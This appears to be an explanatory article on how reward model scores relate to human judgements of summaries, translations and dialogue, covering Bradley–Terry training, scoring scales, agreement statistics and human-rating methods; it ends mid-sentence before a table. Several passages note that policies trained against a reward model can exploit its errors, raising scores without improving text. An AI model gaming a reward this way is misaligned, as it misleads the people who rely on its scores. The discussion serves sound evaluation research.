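# Reward model scores as measures of output quality in summarisation, translation and dialogue

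## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a trained program that reads a prompt and the text produced in response, called the output, and returns a single number, the reward score. The score predicts how much people would like the output. The prompt may be a question, an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. Companies that build language models use reward scores to choose among several outputs, to train the models that write them, and to report whether a new version is better than the last.

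Reward models are needed because a language model in training produces far more text than paid readers could judge. Researchers long relied on ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, which measure how much an output's wording overlaps with a text that a person wrote for the same input. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for summary quality and instead trained a model on people's choices between summaries.

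For all these uses, output quality means what competent people with enough time and information would find on careful reading. Nobody observes it directly. A reward model learns from the choices of particular readers working under particular conditions, so its score estimates their choices, which are themselves estimates of quality.

### From human choices to a number

Stiennon and colleagues began by gathering Reddit posts and several candidate summaries of each. Some summaries came from the policy, the language model whose outputs the reward model would score and help improve. Others came from earlier versions of the policy and from the people who wrote the posts. Paid labellers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The published data set contains about 65,000 of these choices.

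In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training data and predicting new choices less well. Training on all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem.

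The scorer itself starts as a language model. Its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, makes way for a new one that puts out a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the number comes out higher for the output that people chose. The rule connecting numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is then

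P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the training loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen output preferred to rejected output).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons.

If two summaries score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, that the labeller prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the first summary and 1.31 if they picked the second, in which case training pulls the two scores closer together. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%, a difference of 3 to 95%, and equal scores to an even chance. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Adding 5 to both scores, giving 6.2 and 5.2, doesn't change the probability or the loss, because the difference is still 1.0.

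A single score per output can reproduce people's choices only if those choices are consistent with each other. If readers pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores imply that they pick A over C 88% of the time. Readers may pick A over C only 60% of the time, perhaps because they notice different features in different pairs. No set of scores then fits all three figures, and training produces a compromise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact score exists if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. When it exists, it is unique except for an added constant.

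### What is arbitrary about the scale

A reward model is trained on comparisons between two outputs for the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts have no common zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt, say 5 for one article and −40 for the next, leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. If a summary of one article scores 1.2 and a reply to an unrelated question scores 4.0, the training loss therefore gives no reason to think the reply is the better text.

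Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers their labellers had written, because adding a constant to every score does not change the loss. A score above 0 then loosely means "better than typical human-written text". But shifting every score by the same amount does not change the differences between prompts.

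Scores from different reward models are even harder to compare. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who tested more than 100 reward models on their benchmark *RewardBench 2*, note that the models' score ranges may differ widely and in ways that are not apparent. To compare which texts different models favoured, they first converted every score to a rank. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem when combining several reward models into one, because the median or minimum of several scores is meaningless if each model's scores have a different zero point for the prompt. They added a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Scorers trained on absolute labels for single texts, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not need this penalty because their zero point is not arbitrary.

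A more principled zero is the score of a reference output for each prompt. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract the reference's score from the output's score, which gives the log odds that people would prefer the output to the reference. For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they used the 85th-percentile score among 64 outputs from the starting model. The difference has a clear meaning on any prompt, but it still doesn't measure how much better one text is than another. In their example, two outputs beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The two scores differ by 2.3 points, more than twice the gap in the example of the two summaries, but a reader who already finds the reference good would see little difference in quality between the outputs.

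Subtracting a reference score also removes useful information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward model scores to select outputs from a pool that spanned many prompts. The pool came from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated outputs for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of outputs with the highest raw scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, against 2.83 for a random pick. Subtracting from each score the mean score of separately generated answers to the same prompt left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected outputs for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better answers overall than others, and the subtraction removed this difference, which the raw scores had partly reflected.

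Three of those six reward models were trained only on pairwise preferences, so their training loss gave the prompt-level part of the score no reason to carry any information. It still carried some, because the models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points when that part was removed. Raw scores can therefore be somewhat useful across prompts, but the training doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked against ratings for the particular reward model and prompts.

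Reward models can also be trained specifically to make scores comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match the average human rating of each prompt's outputs. At the larger of two sizes, these models selected sets rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by otherwise identical models trained without that target. The models without the target were slightly better at ranking outputs within a prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%). *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on satisfaction signals from real conversations, with one ordered scale for all prompts, and reports that its scores were more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models. In the HelpSteer test, the set it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the other six. People could also compare outputs to different prompts, which would give the scores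 for those prompts a common zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement to limit comparisons to outputs from the same prompt.

### Other ways to get a score

Preference-trained reward models are one of several kinds of scorer. Another is the learned metric, which came from research on evaluation and is trained on human ratings for one task. COMET and MetricX, for example, are learned metrics for translation. A learned metric predicts the rating itself, so its units come from the raters' scale, often after some rescaling. Many learned metrics compare the output with a reference text, but some don't need one, such as CometKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET with 550 million parameters.

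An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade outputs, with no special training required. Malik and colleagues prompted judges either to pick the best of four outputs or to score one output at a time from 1 to 10. These scores are coarse but can be refined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled scores for commercial judges, and for open models they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes such scorers as generative because they produce text or next-word probabilities, whereas discriminative models use a dedicated layer to output a number.

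Rubric scorers write down what counts as a good output, while judges usually leave it implicit, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses this difference to separate the two. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one therefore scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. Warnings such as "avoids misinformation" weigh 0.9, whereas other designs, like the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), give undesirable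 properties a negative weight.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the fixed sum in most of their tests. A model trained on such marks reached 35.9% on a set of medical conversations, against 23.9% for one trained on marks given without a rubric. The medical test grades answers by rubrics that physicians wrote, which may favour a model trained with rubrics. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics, but not between lenient and demanding ones, so 0.85 on one rubric may not represent the same quality as 0.85 on another.

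### What people do with the score

The simplest use is best-of-n, which samples n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy. The zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, but this doesn't affect the choice because all n outputs answer the same prompt. Developers also collect the selected outputs as training data. If they then discard the lowest-scoring outputs across the whole data set, they are comparing scores between prompts, and the differing zero points can affect which outputs are discarded.

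Best-of-n still changes which outputs the user sees. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions over outputs are identical and grows as one moves away from the other. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n for this divergence, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm (PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, in the early work) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers seldom use the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty:

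reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for drift. At 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main experiments, an output that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start of training loses 0.23 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its predictions have some basis. The penalty slows overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, but it does not correct the reward model's errors.

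In theory, the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't matter here either. Under this objective, the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt.

The third use is evaluation. A developer reports the average score over a set of test prompts, or a win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or automatic judge prefers the new system's output. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose between versions of their model. They also used them to pick the winner of a contest in which two authors each spent an hour writing introductory prompts for GPT-3.

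A reward model used to train a policy is a poor measure of that policy's quality, because the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore evaluated their policies with a larger reward model. Since that model was trained on the same data and might make the same errors, they also used an LLM judge that had not been trained on the data.

### One job, two literatures

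Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that scoring text for training and scoring it for evaluation are the same task. Both estimate how good people would find a generated text. Both become less reliable when the score depends on a spurious feature, a property such as length that raises the score without improving the text. For a while, methods moved easily between the two uses. Researchers introduced the metric BLEURT in 2020, tested it in the annual WMT competition for translation metrics, and by 2021 were using it as a reward for training translation systems. In Gehrmann's account, the two lines of work separated with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and researchers in each began to rediscover the other's findings under different names.

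Gehrmann's account is slightly unfair to the newer field. The InstructGPT paper briefly evaluates its reward model, though Gehrmann writes that it doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and found that the models predicted other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

The main evidence is a citation count by Gehrmann, who took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave roughly 10,000 citations per field and year. He classed a cited paper as evaluation if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as reward modelling if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations were from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to other reward model papers. The equivalent share for metrics papers was 15 to 20%, since a paper on summary metrics also cites a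 good deal of work on summarisation. Reward model papers mostly cited recent work and papers from machine learning conferences. In 2025 the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers.

Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures. The keywords miss relevant papers that use other words, and the sample of papers on LLM judges was too small to support a conclusion. The analysis also lacks a comparison with two neighbouring fields known to communicate well, so it is hard to say how low 10% is. Still, the pattern held when he used only the top 100 or 200 papers, which is fair evidence that the fields seldom cite each other. Gehrmann also reports two small experiments on whether this harms them.

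The paper concedes that reward models differ from metrics. A metric usually measures one aspect of quality under a definition that other organisations can share. A reward model for a chatbot has to score responses to almost any kind of request, and its criteria for a good answer include when to refuse and what counts as offensive. Those criteria are one company's policies, so a reward model built around them may do badly on a public benchmark and still work as intended. The data also differ, because a reward model should reflect the preferences of a broad audience.

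Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but not to merge, partly because of these differences and partly because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A scorer may track human preferences well on ordinary text but less well on unusual text, and optimising against the scorer pushes outputs towards unusual text. If everyone trained and evaluated with the same few scorers and benchmarks, a shared flaw would misdirect training and also go undetected in evaluation. This concern seems right, and it also led Eisenstein and colleagues to add a second evaluator.

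### What "the reward went up" can mean

Suppose a developer announces that a new version of a model has raised the average reward score by 1.0. Taken literally, this claim is only about the score, and it is easy to verify. The increase has a definite meaning if the same reward model scored both versions on the same prompts, because the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores then cancels out. If the reward model or the prompts changed, different zero points could produce a gap of any size.

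A higher average reward score does not by itself show that people would choose the new outputs more often. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a score difference of 1.0 into a 73% preference rate, but it applies to a pair of outputs, not to an average. If the score falls by 1 on nine prompts and rises by 19 on the tenth, the average rises by 1.0, yet the formula predicts that people will prefer the new version only 34% of the time. The prediction for each pair also depends on the reward model scoring the outputs correctly, even though similar outputs may have been rare among those the labellers compared.

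Most people care about whether the text is better, and a higher preference rate is evidence of that only to the extent that the people choosing can tell. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Those preferences can include habits, such as a systematic taste for familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that a Bradley–Terry score can represent such habits perfectly. The score then predicts every choice correctly but still ranks the worse text higher wherever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that readers noticed.

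## How is a reward score checked against human judgement?

Researchers check scorers against human judgement in two ways. In an agreement test, they score a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated and measure how well the scores match the ratings. In a fresh comparison, a developer uses the scorer to select outputs or train a policy, and people then compare the new outputs with the old ones. Only a fresh comparison shows whether the text improved, but each one needs new ratings, whereas an agreement test is easy to repeat once the ratings exist.

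A scorer can pass the agreement test and fail the fresh comparison, because selecting for high scores also selects for mistakenly high scores. Suppose that one output in 100 has a flaw, such as a confident false claim, that lifts its score above all others, and that the scorer ranks every other output correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a flawed output, so the scorer gets at least 98% of pairs right. But if it is used to pick the best of 100 samples, it will pick a flawed one whenever at least one is present. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, so 63% of the selected outputs will have the flaw, compared with 1% of all outputs. The rated set may also lack the unusual kinds of text that reinforcement learning produces.

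Many researchers never run a fresh comparison with human judgement. In *Pearmut*, a paper presenting software for collecting human ratings, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 ACL conferences and found that 55 (67%) reported no human evaluation. The share was even higher in a 2021 review by Marie and colleagues, at more than 90% of 769 papers. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that without human ratings, researchers can raise scores on an automatic metric and draw false conclusions from the gain.

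### How people rate outputs

Both tests depend on human ratings, which researchers can collect in several ways. In a blind pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt, in random order and without the systems' names, and picks the better one. These choices give a win rate directly and resemble the ones that reward models are trained on. They don't show how much better the chosen output was, or whether both were bad.

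On a rating scale, raters give each output a number. A Likert scale has a few labelled steps, for example from 1 for "very poor" to 7 for "excellent". Translation researchers often use direct assessment, a scale from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsher than others, so a system can score lower by chance if a harsh rater sees more of its outputs. Zouhar and Kocmi note this risk when software assigns items at random, because random assignment does not guarantee that raters are balanced across systems.

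Error-marking methods require raters to identify the errors behind a score. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater highlights each error in a translation, labels it minor or major, and assigns it a category such as mistranslation. A formula then adds up the penalties, commonly 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks errors and their severity without categorising them, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. In one variant, an automatic tool marks suspected errors first and the rater corrects its marks. This saves work, but a rater who accepts the tool's suggestions may agree with similar tools more than an independent rater would.

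Collecting human judgements takes time. In a trial by Zouhar and Kocmi, ten bilingual people marked a total of 540 translations with ESA. Their sessions lasted an hour on average, so each person marked roughly one translation a minute.

### Agreement on individual outputs

The plainest measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the output that people preferred also has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Kendall's τ (tau) expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. If C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order, and there are no ties, then

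τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so a pairwise accuracy of 60% corresponds to a τ of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Pearson's correlation, r, also depends on the size of the differences. It divides the covariance of the scores and ratings by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. A scorer that ranks every output correctly but squeezes all the good ones into a narrow range has a τ of 1 and a lower r. Pearson's r is also sensitive to extreme values. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added a single extreme point to a noisy set of scores, which brought r to 0.99 while τ was 0.82. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so pairwise accuracy or τ is a better guide. Averaging scores also requires the distances between them to be right.

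The choice of pairs also matters, because reward scores for different prompts may not share a zero point. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared 25 to 35 metrics with human ratings on each of six translation datasets. On translations from Czech into Ukrainian, CometKiwi's correlation with human ratings was 0.42 across all translations but only 0.16 among translations of the same sentence. Some of the larger figure probably reflects differences between easy and hard sentences. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer choosing among several translations of one sentence.

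Ties complicate all of these measures. Under MQM, two translations without errors receive the same rating, and good systems produce many error-free translations. Deutsch and colleagues found that in one English–German dataset, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had tied ratings, and in 40% of all pairs both translations were error-free. Several versions of Kendall's τ ignore pairs that people rated as equal, so a scorer gets no credit for rating them as equal too. Suppose people rate six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to outputs that people rated as equal. Three versions of τ used in the annual WMT competition give the second scorer a perfect score and the first 0.78.

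Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a correct pair. In the example, this gives accuracies of 93% and 60%, in line with the number of mistakes. Counting ties this way creates a problem for scorers that produce long decimals, because they almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. MetricX tied on fewer than 1% of pairs, while GEMBA, an LLM judge, tied on 47% to 70% when it ran on GPT-4. Tie calibration addresses this by treating two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, and it picks the threshold that gives the best agreement with people.

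The handling of ties can also inflate the reported correlation. If all the translations of a sentence have the same score, τ is undefined, and the WMT calculation left that sentence out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores to a few values, so translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank, tended to tie, and their sentences dropped out. The reported correlation rose by a large margin, although rounding had only removed information from the scores.

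Calibration has another meaning for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people do prefer it. For example, people should choose the higher-scoring output in 73% of the pairs for which the formula predicts 73%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't test this, because doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a prediction of 73% to 88%.

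### From individual outputs to whole systems

The measures so far describe segment-level agreement, which is agreement on single outputs (translation researchers call each test item a segment). To measure system-level agreement, researchers average each system's scores and human ratings separately, then compare the two rankings of systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) defines pairwise accuracy for both levels, using pairs of translations at the segment level and pairs of systems at the system level.

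A scorer's correlation with human judgement can differ greatly between the two levels. On a Japanese–English dataset that Gao and colleagues used, BLEU's system-level correlation with people was 0.94, while its average correlation among translations of the same sentence was 0.19. Averaging explains most of the gap. If the errors on the dataset's 1,120 sentences are independent, the error in a system's average is about 33 times smaller (the square root of 1,120) than the typical error on one sentence. Averaging can therefore let even a poor scorer put systems in roughly the right order when they differ a lot in quality.

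Averaging doesn't remove errors that all of one system's outputs share. If a scorer favours long answers and one system writes longer answers than another, that system keeps its advantage however many items are averaged. A scorer can therefore be good at ranking individual outputs and still pick the wrong winner between two similar systems. Results also differed by level in the 2025 WMT competition, where large language models did well at the system level, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better than them at the segment level (Lavie et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

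The relevant level of agreement depends on how the score is used. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning rely on the scores of individual outputs, so segment-level agreement matters for them. Deutsch and colleagues also consider segment-level agreement closer to uses in which a metric improves the text. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better needs system-level agreement.

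System-level figures are also less precise, because there are few systems to compare. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found that on a dataset of 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, including a five-way tie. Pairwise accuracy also counts every pair equally, whether people found one system clearly better or could hardly tell the two apart.

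Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, asks whether the scorer is as sure of the winner as the human ratings are. For each pair of systems they run a permutation test. It randomly swaps the two systems' results on each sentence, many times over, and counts how often the swapped data show a lead at least as large as the real one. The resulting p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. Running the test on the human ratings and again on the scores gives two p-values, and

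soft pairwise accuracy = average over system pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(scorer)|

If the human p-value is 0.01 and the scorer's is 0.40, both rank the same system higher, so pairwise accuracy is 1. Soft pairwise accuracy is only 0.61, because the scores barely show a difference that was obvious to people. If the p-values are 0.48 and 0.52, the rankings are opposite, so pairwise accuracy is 0, but soft pairwise accuracy is 0.96. On the dataset with 21 metrics, the soft version gave each metric a different value and found significant differences between 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics, compared with 108 for the ordinary version. WMT adopted the soft version as its official system-level measure in 2024. Gao and colleagues object that a p-value is neither a measure of the size of a difference nor a calibrated probability, and they regard soft pairwise accuracy as a rule of thumb.

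Whichever formula is used, the result depends on which systems are in the test. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that MQM ratings combine errors of meaning with errors of fluency. If the systems differ mainly in how well they preserve meaning, the human ranking mostly reflects meaning, and scorers sensitive to meaning rank highest. The balance between meaning and fluency varies substantially between WMT datasets, so a scorer's rank in one year may partly reflect which teams entered.

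### How far human disagreement limits the result

People disagree, so even a perfect scorer would not match every rating. In SEAHORSE, a large collection of ratings of summaries, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on whether an article supported its summary. Gehrmann tested several LLM judges on the same question, and they matched the human answers 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other.

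Suppose each rater independently has a probability q of giving the answer that a careful reading would support. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 73% gives a q of 84%. Even a scorer that was always right would therefore be expected to match a single rater only 84% of the time. On the same assumptions, a judge that matches single raters 70% to 74% of the time is right in 80% to 85% of cases, about as often as one human rater.

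Using more raters per item raises this ceiling. In this model, the majority vote of three raters is right 93% of the time, so a perfect scorer would match it 93% of the time. Combining ratings makes it easier to tell an excellent scorer from a perfect one, which is difficult with single ratings.

The calculation depends on the raters' errors being independent. But raters may share habits and make the same mistakes, and a scorer can then increase its agreement with them by reproducing those mistakes. Agreement among scorers does not prove accuracy either. Two of the models in Gehrmann's experiment gave the same answer 89% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other, but neither matched the human answers especially well. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text.

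### A small improvement and a weak scorer

A simple example shows what a modest pairwise accuracy means for a comparison of two systems. Suppose people prefer system B to system A on 55% of items. The scorer matches people's choice on 60% of items, and its errors have nothing to do with which system wrote the output. B gets the higher score whenever people prefer B and the scorer is right, or people prefer A and the scorer is wrong:

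0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51

People prefer B in 55% of comparisons, but the scorer, which is 60% accurate, prefers it in only 51%. B's lead over an even split therefore shrinks from 5 points to 1. In general, the scorer multiplies the lead by twice its accuracy minus 1, which equals Kendall's τ and is 0.2 here. B still comes out ahead, and with enough test items it would do so at any accuracy above 50%.

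The difficulty is the number of items needed. The standard error of a share close to one half is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of items, so a 1-point lead equals two standard errors only when n reaches 10,000. Asking people directly would take only 400 comparisons, because a 5-point lead is two standard errors at that size. Both figures are minimums, because chance will push the observed lead below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes roughly twice as many items in either case.

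Automatic scores are cheap, so 20,000 of them may be affordable. A small bias does more damage. Suppose the scorer slightly favours A's style, so that it matches people on 62% of the items where they prefer A but only 58% of those where they prefer B. Its overall accuracy is 59.8%, practically the same as before. But B now gets the higher score on only

0.55 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.38 = 0.49

of the items, and the scorer names the wrong winner. Collecting more scores makes the wrong answer look more certain. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this kind of error unless the researcher calculates it separately for the items that each system won.

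### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

A developer can combine a few reliable human ratings with many less reliable reward scores by using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Gao and colleagues adapted it to compare two systems.

For each item, let d be the human rating of B's output minus the rating of A's, and let f be the same difference in scores. People rate both systems' outputs on L items. The scorer handles those items and U more that nobody rates. The estimate of B's true lead is

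estimate = λ × (mean of f on the U unrated items) + mean of (d − λ × f) on the L rated items

where λ sets how much weight the scores get. At λ = 0 the formula uses the human ratings alone. Suppose people rate 100 items and give B an average lead of 3 points. On those items the scorer shows a lead of 5, but on 10,000 unrated items it shows only 4. The rated items were apparently a little kinder to B than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 4 + (3 − 0.5 × 5) = 2.5, half a point below the human average.

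A constant bias in the scorer cancels out. If the scorer adds 2 points to B on every item because of B's style, the mean of f rises equally on rated and unrated items, and the two increases offset each other. More generally, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the scorer, provided that the rated items are a random sample of the same kind of items as the unrated ones. The ratings also have to cover the outputs being evaluated, so ratings of a policy's outputs from before training can't correct the scores of its outputs from after training.

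The quality of the scorer determines how many ratings the method saves. The λ that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = Cov(d, f) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(f))

and with that choice the variance of the estimate is

Var(d)/L × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between d and f across items. Human ratings alone would give a variance of Var(d)/L. If unrated items are plentiful, U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the method needs only 1 − ρ² times as many ratings for the same precision. A correlation of 0.6 saves 0.6², or 36%, so 256 ratings do the work of 400. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, which still leaves 364. With only 800 unrated items for 80 rated ones, the saving at 0.6 falls to 33%.

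Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets in which people had rated every translation, so the true difference between any two systems was known. They hid most of the ratings and tried to recover the differences. Nominal 95% confidence intervals computed from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. These intervals were narrow because there were many scores, but they were often centred too far from the true difference. With the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

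To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues averaged ρ² over all pairs of systems in a dataset. This average, which they call the prediction-powered saving ratio, is the expected share of human ratings that a metric saves. Learned metrics had the highest ratios on all six datasets, and BLEU saved very few ratings.

| Dataset | Metric with the largest saving | Its saving | BLEU's saving | BLEU's system-level correlation |
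|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% | 0.69 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 0.76 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 0.90 |

Close agreement with people at the system level did not guarantee that a metric would save many human ratings. BLEU ranked the Japanese–English systems almost as people did but would have saved fewer than 2 ratings in 100. On the Chinese–English data, a version of MetricX had the highest system-level correlation, 0.98, but came eighth in ratings saved. The number of ratings saved depends on how well a metric predicts differences on individual items, so ranking the metrics by savings gave an order much closer to segment-level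 rankings than to system-level ones.

Using the best metric for its dataset would only reduce the number of ratings a team needs from 400 to between 326 and 363. Metrics predicted the difference in rating between two translations of a sentence less well than they predicted the rating of a single translation. Averaged over metrics and system pairs, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.25 for differences and 0.27 to 0.43 for single ratings. All six datasets are from translation, so the reduction could be larger or smaller in summarisation or dialogue.

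Gao and colleagues counted how many ratings each metric saved, and the totals closely followed the predicted savings, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across metrics. In simulations with 20 rated items, however, the standard significance test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because 20 items are too few to estimate the variances and λ reliably. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. Estimates are also more precise when people rate both systems on the same items. On the three 2022 datasets, rating the systems on different items more than doubled the average variance of the corrected estimate, a much larger increase than any metric could offset.

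## Do higher reward scores mean better summaries?

The first summarisation systems trained by reinforcement learning mostly used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, as the reward. ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well, but training depends on the scores of individual summaries.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how poorly ROUGE scores matched human ratings of individual summaries. They used 500 news articles with five summaries each, four from automatic systems and one from a person. Crowd workers had rated every summary for overall quality from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. The team counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only 41% of the summaries identified as good using ROUGE-2,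 which counts shared word pairs, met that standard.

They then trained a scorer on the human ratings. Its inputs are the article and the summary, and it needs no human-written reference. Its scores correlated at 0.51 with human ratings held out from training, and people had also rated 56% of the summaries it scored as good to be good.

The learned score also produced better summaries than ROUGE when used as the reward. Böhm and colleagues trained one summariser twice, once with each reward, and asked three people to rate the results on 20 articles. The version trained on the learned score got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained version on 15%, even though the ROUGE-trained version had the higher ROUGE score (40.9 against 39.2). The ROUGE-trained version also wrote six summaries with redundant sentences, compared with two for the other version. In a separate test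 on 30 articles, five people ranked three systems in the reverse order of their ROUGE scores. Those systems differed in design as well as in reward, so the test on 20 articles is better evidence of the reward's effect, but it is very small.

### Training on 65,000 human choices

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same idea with much larger models and far more data. They used 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

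In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average. This time the company hired about 80 contractors, trained them and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one set of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%.

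The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did. The table gives the agreement rates for pairs of summaries written by the same model. Supervised models are trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and 1.3B and 6.7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

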